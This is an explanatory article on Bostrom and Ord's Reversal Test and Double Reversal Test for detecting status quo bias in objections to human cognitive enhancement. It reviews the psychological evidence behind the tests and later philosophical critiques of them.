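# Bostrom and Ord's Reversal Test for Status Quo Bias

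## Status quo bias and the Reversal Test of 2006

The Reversal Test checks whether opposition to a change rests on reasons or on a bias towards things as they are. Oxford philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord introduced it in *The Reversal Test* (2006), a paper in the journal *Ethics*. Suppose somebody thinks it would be bad to raise some quantity, such as average human intelligence. The person then considers lowering it instead. If that seems bad too, the person needs to explain why the present level is better than both higher and lower levels.

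Bostrom and Ord developed the test for the debate over human enhancement, the use of technology to improve human capacities beyond what health requires. They thought much of the opposition to enhancement came from a general reluctance to depart from the status quo, and wanted a way to check whether this was true.

### The dispute over enhancement

By the early 2000s, people were debating enhancement in public as well as in academia. Critics included Leon Kass, the bioethicist who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who published *Our Posthuman Future* in 2002. The political philosopher Michael Sandel followed in 2004 with "The Case against Perfection", an essay in the *Atlantic Monthly*. Bostrom had defended genetic enhancement in 2003 as a transhumanist, someone who thinks people should be free to use technology to go beyond present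 human limits. Ainsley Newson, Robert Williamson and James Hudson, among others, had also argued that enhancement could have large benefits.

Some critics worried that cleverer people might get bored sooner, compete harder or invent worse weapons. Others feared that if only some people could get the treatment, inequality would grow and the enhanced might oppress everybody else. Sandel feared the loss of an "openness to the unbidden", roughly parents' willingness to take their children as they come. Some critics doubted that there was much to gain. The bioethicist Søren Holm suggested that an advantage disappears once everybody has it, asking what status Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would have if everybody could go there.

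Supporters were puzzled that critics thought better mental faculties would be worth nothing just because other people had them too, and that people who distrust biological improvements to thinking so readily approve of schools. Accusing the critics of a bias against new things would not settle the dispute, because the critics could reply that supporters were biased in favor of them.

Bostrom and Ord narrow this dispute to one question, which is whether a medically safe and affordable way of raising intelligence would have good long-term consequences on balance. They use genetic engineering as a concrete example, though the argument does not depend on it, and "intelligence" can stand for memory, verbal fluency, abstract reasoning or any other mental ability. The question is consequentialist, meaning that it concerns only how good or bad the outcomes are. They leave open whether there are also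 deontological constraints, moral limits on action that hold even when crossing them would bring better outcomes. The distinction matters because some critics object to the act of intervening in human nature as well as to its effects. Bostrom and Ord remark that it is sometimes hard to tell which of these objections Kass is making.

Nobody can calculate the answer to the narrow question, because the social and political effects of a cleverer population are unpredictable, and even a person who knew all of them might not know how to weigh the good against the bad. Decisions about getting married or backing a major social reform raise the same problems. In all these cases people rely on intuitive judgement, which can go wrong because they lack facts or because they are biased. Bostrom and Ord argue that removing a strong bias will sometimes do more good than collecting more facts.

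### The evidence for status quo bias

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. The preference must be irrational, so someone with good grounds for fearing a change isn't biased in this sense, and neither is someone who just likes how things are. An experiment in which people stick with what they have therefore isn't enough to show bias, since they might have a sensible reason.

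Bostrom and Ord's first piece of evidence is an experiment in which students filled in a short questionnaire and were then paid, one group with decorated mugs and the other with large Swiss chocolate bars. Anyone could swap by holding up a card with the word "Trade" on it, but about 90% kept what they had. Because the rewards were assigned by chance, about half of the students should have preferred the other item and traded. Psychologists call this the endowment effect, in which people value a thing more once they own it.

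Bostrom and Ord doubt that the mug result shows bias. The students may have become fond of the mug as soon as it was theirs, and it is rational to keep a mug you have come to like more. The fondness itself could just be a fact about human emotions, neither rational nor irrational. They think ethical judgement is different. Someone judging whether a world of cleverer people would be better is trying to get the answer right, and being used to the present world is no evidence about which world is better.

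Later research still finds the endowment effect, though in a weaker form. Fehr and Kübler (2022), in *The Endowment Effect in the General Population*, ran the exchange experiment inside a representative survey of German households. Interviewers gave participants either a microfibre towel or a notebook with a pen, each worth about 5 euros, and offered a swap at the end of the interview. People traded in 32% of about 2,800 decisions, compared with the 50% expected without an endowment effect and roughly 10% in the student experiment. The social setting can matter too. *How the Custom Suppresses the Endowment Effect*, a study in New Caledonia, found a strong effect in two conditions, one with French and one with Kanak participants, and none in two others.

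Fondness is a less likely explanation when the choice is hypothetical. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, asked people to imagine inheriting a large sum from a great-uncle and choosing between a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Other participants read that a significant part of the money was already in one of these, and that switching would cost almost nothing. Participants chose an option much more often when it was the existing investment.

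Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of these scenarios online with American participants, a little over 300 in each of two rounds, and registered their plans in advance. The effect replicated in three scenarios: the investments, a choice of how to divide a road-safety budget, and a choice between jobs at different colleges. It was weakest for the investments, and was not statistically significant for the moderate-risk company alone, which is the case Bostrom and Ord quote. It did not replicate for the choice of colour for a car already on order. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because changing the colour only requires telling the dealer and carries almost no uncertainty, whereas people can read hidden costs and risks into a change of job. If they are right, these experiments partly measure ordinary caution.

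*Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo* (Hartman, Doane and Woo, 1991) comes closer to real life, with a survey of how Californian households value a reliable electricity supply. Customers, some with much more reliable service than others, compared six combinations of reliability and price, including their current one. In the high-reliability group, 60.2% preferred their own service and only 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the low-reliability group, 58.3% preferred their own and only 5.8% wanted the more reliable one. These results are striking if the two groups had similar tastes, but they may not have, because households were not randomly assigned their service. A family that has lived with power cuts for years may have adapted to them, and would then benefit less than others from paying for more reliability.

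The last and most famous experiment is about wording. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% took the sure option. The other group chose between the same programmes, described by the number of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group took the sure option, although 200 survivors out of 600 is the same outcome as 400 deaths.

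Neither programme in this problem is the status quo, so the problem bears on status quo bias indirectly, through loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that people weigh losses on average 1.955 times as heavily as gains. Most changes bring both gains and losses. With a weight of about 2, a change that brings 3 units of good and 2 of harm feels like 3 minus 4, a net loss, so the person turns down a real improvement. It is less clear that this happens in the exchange experiments, since Fehr and Kübler found no relation between how loss-averse people were and whether they traded.

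Replications of the disease problem have mostly succeeded. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an online record of attempts to repeat the 1981 work, lists a large 2014 project, Many Labs, that found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Its 36 teams ran the same experiment, and their joint estimate was between 53% and 67% of the original effect. The effect also appeared in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, and again when the researchers repeated the question in a later wave. David Mandel had argued that the result came from an ambiguity in the wording, but Joe and Leif (2013), in *Exactly*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, removed the ambiguity and still found the effect.

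In one recent failure to replicate the effect, Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, gave a COVID version to 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020 and found a gap of only about 5 percentage points between the two wordings, which was not statistically significant. But Gaines also collected 11 other estimates from the same year, and most were at least as large as the Many Labs figure, which counts against the idea that people think harder when the disease is real. Among his own respondents, the gap was larger for those who knew somebody who had died of COVID, at about 20 points, although there were too few of them to be sure.

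The findings that the 2006 paper relies on have held up fairly well, though the effects are smaller than the early studies reported. The inference from these findings to ethics is weaker, because choosing a towel over a notebook is very different from judging what a more intelligent population would do to the world. Bostrom and Ord say only that a bias found in so many kinds of decision gives some reason to suspect it in judgements about enhancement too, and that one then needs a way to look for it there.

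### How the test works

The test applies to any parameter, meaning a quantity that can go up or down, such as average intelligence, lifespan or a tax rate. It has four steps.

  1. Somebody judges that changing the parameter in one direction, for example raising average intelligence, would have bad consequences overall.
  2. That person considers the opposite change. Would safely lowering average intelligence have good consequences overall?
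  3. If the answer is no, the burden of proof (the duty to give reasons for a view) falls on the objector, who must "explain why our position cannot be improved through changes to this parameter".
  4. If the objector has no good explanation, there is "reason to suspect" status quo bias.

An objector can avoid the charge of bias at the second step by answering that lower intelligence would be better. Someone who thinks that humanity is already too clever, and that slightly duller people would build fewer weapons, may be wrong but shows no special attachment to the present level. Bostrom and Ord expect that few critics of enhancement would say this. Most would call a fall in intelligence bad, which commits them to the claim that present human intelligence is at a local optimum, a value from which a small change in either direction makes things worse.

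A local optimum need not be the best value overall. Somebody at the top of a small hill can only go down from there, even if there is a mountain a few miles away. But hilltops are rare compared with slopes. If a parameter can take a wide range of values and only a few are local optima, it would be a coincidence for the present value to be one of them. This is the whole reason for shifting the burden of proof to the objector, who has claimed, perhaps without noticing, that something unlikely is true.

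An invented example shows how unlikely it is that a small increase and a small decrease would both make things worse. Suppose the parameter lies on a scale from 0 to 100 and its present value is 50. Suppose also that outcomes improve smoothly up to a single peak and worsen symmetrically beyond it, and that the peak is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. A step up of 1 makes things worse only if the peak lies below 50.5, because otherwise the step ends at least as close to the peak as it began. Likewise, a step down of 1 makes things worse only if the peak lies above 49.5. Both steps therefore make things worse only if the peak lies between 49.5 and 50.5, which is 1 unit out of 100, so the chance is 1%.

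With a larger step of 20 in either direction, both changes are bad whenever the peak lies between 40 and 60, which has a 20% chance. So rejecting both a huge increase and a huge decrease in intelligence is not very surprising. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test tends to give a less definite verdict when the change is very large. The percentages also depend on the range in which the peak could lie. If there were reason to think that the peak must be between 45 and 55, even a step of 1 would make things worse in both directions 10% of the time.

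The illustration also assumes that the present value is unrelated to where the peak is, which is often false. A room may be at 20 degrees because somebody adjusted the thermostat until it was comfortable, and that person's not wanting it warmer or colder would be no reason to suspect bias. Suppose that in the example there is a 30% chance that some process has already moved the parameter to its peak, and a 70% chance that the present value is arbitrary. The chance that both small steps are bad is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 31%, up from 1%. An objector who can point to such a process has a real answer to the test, and for biological traits evolution is an obvious candidate.

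### The argument from evolution

Bostrom and Ord accept that evolution can sometimes supply the answer. If a larger or smaller human heart, relative to the body, had worked better, people with such hearts would have left more descendants, and the average would have moved. Someone who opposes both bigger and smaller hearts can use this argument to shift the burden of proof back to whoever thinks the average heart is the wrong size.

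The argument applies to another trait only if the trait plays the same role now as it did in the Pleistocene, the long period of ice ages in which humans evolved. It must involve the same trade-offs, natural selection must have had enough time to reach the best value, and what was good for reproduction then must be good for people's lives now. Bostrom and Ord think the heart may well meet all these conditions, but they give four reasons why intelligence does not.

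The environment has changed. A sweet tooth was useful when high-calorie food was scarce and starvation was a danger, but it is harmful in a rich country where chocolate is always within reach. The demands on the mind have changed at least as much. Reading, arithmetic and long concentration on abstract material matter a great deal in a modern society but mattered little or not at all on the savanna.

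The drawbacks of greater intelligence have changed too. A larger brain burns more energy, which mattered when food was short. A larger head made birth more dangerous before modern obstetrics and caesarean sections, and a long childhood was much riskier ten thousand years ago than it is today. Natural selection may have balanced these drawbacks well against the benefits of intelligence, but it did so for people living in those earlier conditions.

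Evolution may also have failed to produce some possible improvements. Some traits depend on many genes and help only when fully developed, but are a handicap when half-developed. For such a trait to evolve, several mutations might have to occur together by luck, which may never have happened among a limited number of ancestors. A genetic engineer could start from the finished trait and work backwards.

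Finally, natural selection favours traits that spread genes, whether or not they make anyone's life go well. A capacity for cheating, plunder and cruelty may have helped some of our ancestors reproduce, but nobody would call it good for human welfare. People also value knowledge and understanding for reasons beyond survival and reproduction.

The changes in environment and in costs suggest that the best level of intelligence has risen. The gap between reproduction and well-being doesn't by itself suggest whether more or less intelligence would be better; it only removes a reason for trusting the present level. But Bostrom and Ord don't need evolution to show the direction, because the objector has already agreed that less intelligence would be worse. On a smooth curve, if the present value is not at a peak and a small step down makes things worse, then a small step up makes things better.

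### Suspicion and proof

Evolution is one of four defences Bostrom and Ord consider on the objector's behalf. The others appeal to the one-off costs of moving to a new state of affairs (transition costs), the risk of unforeseen losses, and person-affecting ethics, the view that what matters morally is benefit to people who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. An objector who can't make any of the four work isn't necessarily biased. They may have sound reasons they can't put into words, or they may be wrong for another reason, such as overestimating how easily new weapons get built.

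The wording of the test allows for this, since failing it gives only "reason to suspect" bias, and Bostrom and Ord say outright that preferring the status quo is often justified. Elsewhere they claim more. They say at the start that they will show that status quo bias affects the objections to cognitive enhancement. Later they argue that the test removes whatever bias is present, so if someone's judgement changes after they take it, their earlier judgement must have been biased. This seems too quick. Someone who had thought about intelligence mainly in connection with weapons might imagine a less intelligent population, realise that it would also have fewer medicines, and change their mind for that reason. Such a person had overlooked something, which can happen to people with no attachment to the status quo.

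## The Double Reversal Test and the paper's other cases

A person can reject both a rise and a fall in intelligence without claiming that the present level is a local optimum. They might think that the burdens of moving to a better level would outweigh the benefits, or that we have no duty to create people with better lives. Bostrom and Ord answer both defences directly, then offer the Double Reversal Test, which they think answers both at once.

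### The costs of change and duties to future people

The United States still hasn't switched to metric units. Few people doubt that the metric system is better, but the cost of switching might be greater than the benefit. An American who opposes the switch for this reason need not think feet and pounds are a good system.

Transition costs like these weaken the rationale of the simple test, that the present value of a parameter is unlikely to be at a local optimum. In the earlier example with a scale from 0 to 100, there was a 20% chance that steps of 20 up and down from 50 were both bad. Suppose that each unit of distance from the peak reduces value by one unit, and that any move has a one-off cost of 10 units. A step up of 20 is then worthwhile only if the peak lies above 65, and a step down of 20 only if it lies below 35, so the chance that both are bad rises to 30%. A step of 1 can gain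 at most one unit, so it is never worthwhile. A fixed cost therefore gives the strongest reason to keep the status quo when the proposed change is small, where the simple test is otherwise strongest.

Raising intelligence would have transition costs too. Schools might need new curricula for children who learn faster. Tax codes are a compromise between precision and simplicity, and a population that could learn complicated rules quickly might want a different compromise. Some games would become too easy. Enhanced children might have ordinary parents, which could cause friction at home. Bostrom and Ord think these costs are easy to exaggerate. Schools often rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons, nobody would have to change the tax code, and people can invent new games. Bright children already grow up with less bright parents, and nobody thinks these children should have been born less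 intelligent. Above all, society would go through the transition only once but keep the benefits permanently. They admit, though, that nobody can weigh every transition cost against the long-term gains, so people fall back on intuition, which status quo bias may already affect.

The other defence comes from person-affecting ethics. If only people who will exist anyway count, we have no general moral reason to create cleverer people with better lives, because nobody is worse off if those people never exist. We may also have no moral reason to turn ourselves into very different people.

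Bostrom and Ord reply by considering the opposite change. Almost everybody thinks it would be a bad idea to deliberately select embryos with genetic disorders that cause severe intellectual disability. Someone who agrees must either accept moral reasons that are not person-affecting or think the choice would be bad for the existing population. Either way, they need to explain why the same kind of reason doesn't favour selecting for higher intelligence. People alive now might prefer cleverer children, and a more capable generation could support them better in old age and cure more of their diseases. How strong these reasons are depends on the facts, but a person-affecting view doesn't rule them out.

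The argument is simpler for people who are already alive. It would be very foolish to eat lead paint to become a little less intelligent. Someone who thinks a small loss would be bad for them should either agree that a small gain would be good or explain why their current level is the best one. Very large gains are harder to judge, because they might change a person so much that they became somebody else. Bostrom and Ord compare this to growing up, which changes children profoundly but which nobody thinks is bad for them. The comparison is limited, because an adult has many more settled plans and attachments to lose than a child.

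### The poisoned water supply

The Double Reversal Test starts with a hypothetical case in which a chemical gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage, making everybody less intelligent. Nobody can remove the chemical, and there is no other source of water. But scientists have just developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage. Bostrom and Ord think people should obviously take it.

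Many years later the chemical is about to disappear from the water, and people's brains will gradually recover. Because the therapy is permanent, people will end up more intelligent than they were before the poisoning unless they pour more poison into the water or have simple brain surgery. Bostrom and Ord call it absurd to prevent the gain in this way. A population that lets the poison fade ends up in the same position as one that was never poisoned and took the therapy anyway. Bostrom and Ord conclude that if this outcome is good after a poisoning, it is also good without one.

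The Double Reversal Test is for people who think that raising a parameter and lowering it would both be bad. They first imagine that a natural cause is about to push the parameter in one direction, and ask whether it would be good to intervene to hold it in place. If so, they imagine a later time when the natural cause is about to vanish, and ask whether it would be good to undo the intervention. If not, there is a "strong prima facie case" for intervening even without the natural cause, meaning a case that stands unless somebody finds a good reason against it.

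The story separates two meanings of "status quo", the present value of the parameter and whatever will happen if nobody acts. Suppose that average intelligence is 100 on some fixed scale, and that the poison and the therapy each shift it by 10 points.

| Situation | Average if nobody acts | How to keep it at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| There is no poison | Stays at 100 | Do nothing |
| The poison arrives | Falls to 90 | Use the therapy |
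| The poison fades after the therapy | Rises to 110 | Add poison or operate |

Without the poison, the two meanings coincide because leaving things alone keeps the level at 100. A person who refuses the therapy could therefore be attached to that level or to leaving things alone. When the poison fades, leaving things alone lets the level rise to 110, so they can't have both. If they accept the rise, it is hard for them to maintain that 110 is worse than 100.

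Bostrom and Ord also claim that this judgement already takes account of the defences against the simple test. Someone might think that evolution has set intelligence at the right level, that a cleverer society would be too risky, or that adjusting to it would be too burdensome. Each of these would be a reason to stop intelligence from rising as the poison fades. A person who still thinks, all things considered, that stopping the rise would be bad has weighed these reasons and found them too weak.

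### Inaction and costs already paid

People may also keep the gain because keeping it requires no action. Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing to lesser harm from doing something, as when a parent refuses a vaccine that is less dangerous than the disease. Bostrom and Ord mention in a footnote that omission bias may explain some findings that researchers had attributed to status quo bias, and cite a 1992 paper by the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron. But omission bias could equally explain the verdict on the poisoned water, since the same person might stay at 100 in a world without poison and accept 110 after a poisoning, both times because it means doing nothing.

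The ways of undoing the therapy in the story are also distracting because they are repulsive. Suppose instead that a single harmless injection would bring everybody back to 100. Many people would probably still refuse it, but refusing requires no action. Now suppose that the therapy wears off just as the poison disappears, and people will return to 100 unless they take another dose. A preference for inaction can't explain taking the dose, but the choice is now whether to go from 100 to 110 with no poison around, which is the original question about enhancement. It seems difficult to remove the pull of inaction from the story without losing what made the story helpful.

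A separate problem is that by the time the poison fades, people have already paid for the therapy and taken its risks. Let G be the lasting value of being at 110 instead of 100, A the burden of adjusting to the higher level, I the burden and risk of the therapy, and R the burden of undoing it. When the poison fades, letting intelligence rise is worth G − A and preventing the rise is worth −R, so letting it rise is better if G − A is greater than −R. Without any poison, the therapy is worth taking only if G − A is greater than I. If G − A lies between −R and I, a person can therefore consistently refuse both to undo the therapy and to take it in a world without poison. For example, if G is 8, A is 3, I is 6 and R is 4, keeping the gain is 9 units better than undoing it, but taking the therapy in a world without poison loses 1 unit.

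Bostrom and Ord are therefore right about the transition costs that they list. New curricula and harder games belong to A, and people incur these costs when the poison fades, just as they would after an ordinary enhancement. The costs might be lower, because people recover gradually and have time to adapt. The cost of the intervention itself no longer matters once people have had the therapy, but it is small anyway, because the paper assumes that the therapy is safe and affordable. R, however, is large if the only ways to undo the therapy are poison and brain surgery. Even someone who thinks that greater intelligence would be slightly bad could reasonably accept it to avoid such measures.

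Christian Weidemann made a related objection in "Towards a Heuristic for Nanoethics" (2009). He grants that the double test is sometimes useful, but thinks it can confuse matters. For many enhancements, the practical ethical question may be whether anyone can guarantee acceptable transition costs, and how those costs compare with the benefits. This is a good objection to using the test on a real technology, because a story in which everybody has already had a safe therapy is little help to a government deciding whether to fund the trials. It is weaker against the paper's own argument, which assumes a safe and affordable therapy. Few people have used the double test. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, observed that many philosophers had appealed to the simple test, but found no published work that applied the double one.

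Bostrom and Ord themselves look for differences between the poisoned world and ours. People in the story might be used to the therapy by the time its effects show, and so feel less uncomfortable about them, but Bostrom and Ord doubt that this could matter enough to decide the question. Another possible difference is that improving a healthy brain sets a precedent that repairing a damaged one does not. People do seem to judge repair more favorably. In *Enhancing Soldiers for Future Warfare*, a 2025 study, participants rated possible military interventions as less like enhancements and more ethical when they were designed to treat an injury. They also rated irreversible interventions as less ethical, which should count against the permanent therapy in the story. But these ratings were about ethics, and a person can think enhancement is ethically worse than repair while expecting the same consequences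 from both.

Bostrom and Ord reply that a critic who uses the precedent argument would have to show that direct enhancement is much more likely to lead to further enhancement than a repair followed by a natural recovery, and that further enhancement would be bad. They challenge the second claim by imagining a series of poisonings. Each time, people take a therapy to offset the damage, and their intelligence rises when the poison disappears. If each round added 10 IQ points, the average would reach 150 after five rounds. Bostrom and Ord ask at which round people should have gone without the therapy, or kept the poison to prevent the rise.

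The reason is hard to name, but it may be the harm involved in undoing the therapy. Suppose the best level is 130. Every round after the third then makes things somewhat worse, but people might still accept each rise because poisoning themselves to prevent it would be even worse. They could go well past the best level without ever making a decision that looked wrong at the time.

### Life span, inequality, height and parental control

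Bostrom and Ord think the tests also apply to other traits, such as concentration, emotional well-being and the need for sleep. For life span, they cite *Beyond Therapy*, a report in which the President's Council on Bioethics worried that life might be worth less if people lived too long. The Council noticed that this could imply that people already live too long and should give up some of the gains of the past century. It rejected this idea, saying that it would not express "a wish for shorter lifespans than are now the norm", but it also denied that the present average is ideal. It then noted that American life expectancy had risen by thirty years in a century while the maximum life span had hardly changed, and dropped the subject.

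Bostrom and Ord think the Council should have given its readers an argument here, because the test applies to maximum lifespan as well as the average. They also suggest a double version, in which people slow ageing to offset an environmental threat to their health, and the threat then goes away. Should they take up heavy smoking to stop their healthy lives from getting longer? The Council has a partial answer to the simple test, since the problems it raised were about "substantially longer lifespans". Someone can think that 150 years would be too long and 60 too short, and still welcome a few more years than people have now. The Council would find it harder to explain why even a small increase would be bad.

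A critic might also object that the harm to equality would outweigh the benefits if only rich people could afford the enhancement, or if some groups refused it on religious grounds. Bostrom and Ord ask whether society would then be better off if the rich suffered slight brain damage. A critic who says no has to explain why the rich are at just the level of intelligence where a gain and a loss would both make things worse overall. They ask a critic who says yes whether it would have been better if nobody had learned to read when only elites had access to education, and whether it would be better if nobody had expensive AIDS treatments, given that not everybody can get them. This is a strong reply to someone who objects to any increase in inequality. It is weaker against the fear that an enhanced class would oppress everybody else, because that fear is usually about large differences, and slight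 brain damage is the reverse of only a slight enhancement.

Bostrom and Ord admit that their argument does not work for people at the average level of welfare. Enhancing the rich reduces equality and damaging their brains increases it, but for an average person both changes reduce equality. Take three people with welfare levels of 40, 50 and 60. Moving the middle person up to 60 or down to 40 raises the variance, a standard measure of spread, from about 67 to about 89. The middle person's current welfare is therefore a local optimum for equality, so somebody who cares about equality has an unbiased reason against both changes.

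Governments usually have more options than allowing an enhancement or banning it. For example, they could allow it and also offer it affordably through public health care. Bostrom and Ord suggest applying the test to each pair of options. They also suggest applying it to redistribution itself, where anyone who wants neither more nor less should explain why the present amount is best. They think the test may change fewer minds on economic policy than on human modification. If so, people may be less biased about economic policy because they have more practice thinking about it.

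The status quo can be defended in the case of height. Making everybody four inches taller would have no obvious benefit, and existing clothes, buildings and vehicles would be too small. The Double Reversal Test can support the same conclusion. If growth hormone could safely prevent a fall in average height, people might have reason to take it, and then to stop once the cause of the fall had gone. Bostrom and Ord add that the example is not realistic, since average height has risen with better nutrition, and nobody should try to stop that.

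Bostrom and Ord use height to show that the tests do not favour every enhancement. But in their stories, greater height brings less benefit than greater intelligence, and the height intervention is much easier to undo, because people only have to stop taking a hormone. A fairer comparison would use a drug for intelligence that people could also stop taking.

In the case of parental control, some critics of genetic engineering, such as the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, think that it would give the living an unjustifiable power over the unborn. Bostrom and Ord say that their tests cannot fully deal with deontological objections like this one, but can check any claims about consequences that the objections contain. Parents already influence what their children will be like when they choose a partner, delay a pregnancy, screen embryos, eat well while pregnant and raise their children. A critic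 who thinks that more influence would be bad, but that less would not be good, has to explain why the present amount is right.

One possible answer is that parental control is not a single quantity. Someone can approve of taking folic acid to prevent birth defects and disapprove of choosing embryos for intelligence without having a view about the right total amount of control. Sandel may not need this answer, because he values openness to the unbidden and seems to think that parents should have less influence over their children than they do now. Bostrom and Ord therefore accept that his view may pass the test.

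## Objections and proposed revisions since 2007

### Speculation and the burden of proof

Someone who applies the Reversal Test has to judge a technology that doesn't exist yet. In *If and Then* (2007), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, thought that ethicists should not do this at all. He was writing about nanotechnology, where people were debating immortality and mind-reading machines that nobody could build. He noticed that such debates often begin with "if this became possible" and soon treat the possibility as something to prepare for now. He argued that ethical attention is scarce, and that devoting it to unlikely futures leaves less for the technologies that are already changing people's lives.

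Nordmann complains that Bostrom and Ord offer a false choice between believing that human nature cannot be improved and endorsing cognitive enhancement. But they reach this choice only after arguing that the other defences of the status quo fail, and a reader can disagree with them about any of those defences. Someone can also fail the test and still reject enhancement because of a deontological constraint.

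Nordmann's complaint about the burden of proof is more serious. People who want action on global warming have to produce evidence that the threat is real. He says Bostrom and Ord reverse this by asking people who decline to prepare for an unknowable future to justify themselves. He compares them to creationists, who say that if biologists can't prove evolution absolutely, schools should teach creationism as one more unproven theory.

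Clarke answers that the comparison fails. Creationists want equal treatment for their theory, and do not claim that biologists have a special duty to justify themselves. They also want to avoid the overwhelming evidence for evolution, whereas Bostrom and Ord have no similar body of evidence against cognitive enhancement to avoid. The second point is the important one. A simpler reply is that the test begins with a person who has already judged that enhancement would be bad. Somebody who says it is too early to tell has made no such judgement and has nothing to defend. Nordmann might accept this, since he also criticises opponents of enhancement who take on the burden of proof and write long arguments against a technology nobody has.

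Nordmann also objects to treating a human being as a collection of parameters that one can optimise separately. He gives no example, but suppose we score how well things go by adding the levels of intelligence and patience, then subtracting 5 for every point of difference between them. If both are now at 50, the score is 100. Raising intelligence alone by 1 gives 101 − 5 = 96, and lowering it alone by 1 gives 99 − 5 = 94. Raising both traits by 1 gives 102. A person who believed this could reject any change to intelligence alone without being biased and without thinking human nature is at its best.

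Traits that developed together may fit together, which leaves a gap in the argument that local optima are rare. This doesn't defeat the test, because an objector can pass it by naming the trait that would have to increase along with intelligence and explaining why. Saying only that people are complicated isn't enough, because education also changes some abilities more than others.

### Birch's political critique

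Kean Birch, whom Bostrom and Ord had quoted as one of the critics they were arguing against, objected to the politics behind the test in *Neoliberalising Bioethics* (2008). He replied that they had borrowed from economics a picture of people as self-interested individuals who choose rationally with complete information. In his view, this picture makes social problems look like defects in individual bodies that people can pay to fix. A market would supply enhancements to those who could pay for them, and Birch thinks reducing inequality would do more for people's health.

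He also argues that enhancement would have externalities, or effects on people outside the transaction. If parents buy higher intelligence for their child, the child and the company that sells it both gain. But enhanced children might need more expensive schooling, and other people would pay higher taxes or lose other public services.

Birch is wrong that Bostrom and Ord assume complete information, since their argument starts from the lack of it. His point about schooling is a claim about consequences, so the test applies to it. If cleverer children would cost too much to educate, Birch has to consider whether it would be better for children to be slightly less clever and cheaper to teach. Presumably he would say no, and would then have to explain why the present balance between the drawbacks and benefits of intelligence is the right one. His point about markets is stronger, but it is an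 objection only to one way of distributing enhancements.

According to Birch, the test also rests on a logical mistake, because it treats a rise and a fall in intelligence as the same thing on the grounds that both have bad outcomes, when a rise might threaten equality and a fall might threaten justice. But the test requires only that both outcomes be worse than the present one, and they can be worse for different reasons. At any local optimum, the reason against an increase will usually differ from the reason against a decrease, and the objector still has to explain why the two balance at the present level.

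Birch thinks Bostrom and Ord were wrong to dismiss loss aversion as a matter of how a question is worded. He cites the economist Richard Layard, who argued that a loss affects people's happiness twice as much as a gain of the same size. If so, the pain of losing familiar things is a real harm that anyone judging consequences should count. But only people who live through the change feel it. Children born afterwards would not miss a world they had never known, so it is a transition cost, not a lasting reason to prefer the present level.

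Birch also argues that Bostrom and Ord are biased themselves, because they judge the future by the present. He says we think intelligence is good because our society rewards it, and nobody knows whether a future society will. He adds that enhancement benefits a person only if other people stay as they are. But if intelligence were valuable only as an advantage over other people, lowering everyone's intelligence equally would do no harm. Hardly anybody believes this, because a less intelligent population would have fewer doctors able to diagnose a rare disease.

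### Keeping what is valuable

One can also admit that a different world would be better and still have a reason to keep this one. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defended "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. Cohen was a left-wing political philosopher, and this view had little to do with conservative politics. He thought that someone who would happily swap any good thing for a slightly better one cares only about the amount of value in the world, not about the valuable things themselves.

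Cohen distinguished two ways of valuing a thing for more than the value it contains. We can value it as the particular valuable thing it is, or because of its special relation to us. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the first by imagining that Michelangelo could make a more beautiful statue, but only by destroying his *David* and reusing the material. On Cohen's view, we should keep the *David*. They illustrate the second with a bride who may want to keep her wedding dress even if she could have a finer one.

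Cohen himself applied the idea to enhancement. He imagined a man steadily replacing his defective flesh with perfect artificial parts, and called the scene "ghastly". He was also reluctant to remove all of our bad traits, even envy, partly because they help make human beings the creatures we cherish.

Pugh and his co-authors, who are sympathetic to enhancement, think this objection is better than most because it doesn't depend on religion or on the idea that the unnatural is wrong. It also doesn't require human nature to be especially good, since we would have the same reason to preserve a different nature if it were ours. But they argue that it rules out much less enhancement than it first seems to.

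Cohen accepted that other values could outweigh his bias, and thought that justice always did. He also thought that justice requires us to reduce the effects of bad luck, and being born with less talent than others is a matter of luck. Pugh and colleagues conclude that his egalitarianism provides a strong argument for some genetic enhancements.

Some enhancements would also protect what already exists. A drug that prevented the normal loss of memory and hearing in old age would preserve a person's abilities, much as builders preserve an old college by replacing worn stone. In another of their examples, a man takes a drug to reduce the envy that is ruining his marriage, giving up an existing trait to keep a relationship that matters far more to him.

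An improvement can respect what is already there even if it isn't needed to preserve anything. All Souls, Cohen's college at Oxford, has gained plumbing and electricity over the centuries and is still All Souls. A glass tower in the middle of its main quad would be a different kind of change, even if it were beautiful and built slowly. The paper calls the first kind of change "organic", but admits that the idea is hard to define. Average IQ scores have risen over several generations without seeming to destroy anything we should have kept. A pill that had the same effect in a week might be harder to accept, but the objection would then be to the speed of the change.

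Pugh and his co-authors also suspected that Cohen's view was a case of status quo bias. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), Jacob Nebel agreed, but thought that the bias might be rational. He dropped irrationality from the definition of status quo bias, so his disagreement with Bostrom and Ord is partly about terminology. The rest is about whether conservatism gives an objector a good answer to the test.

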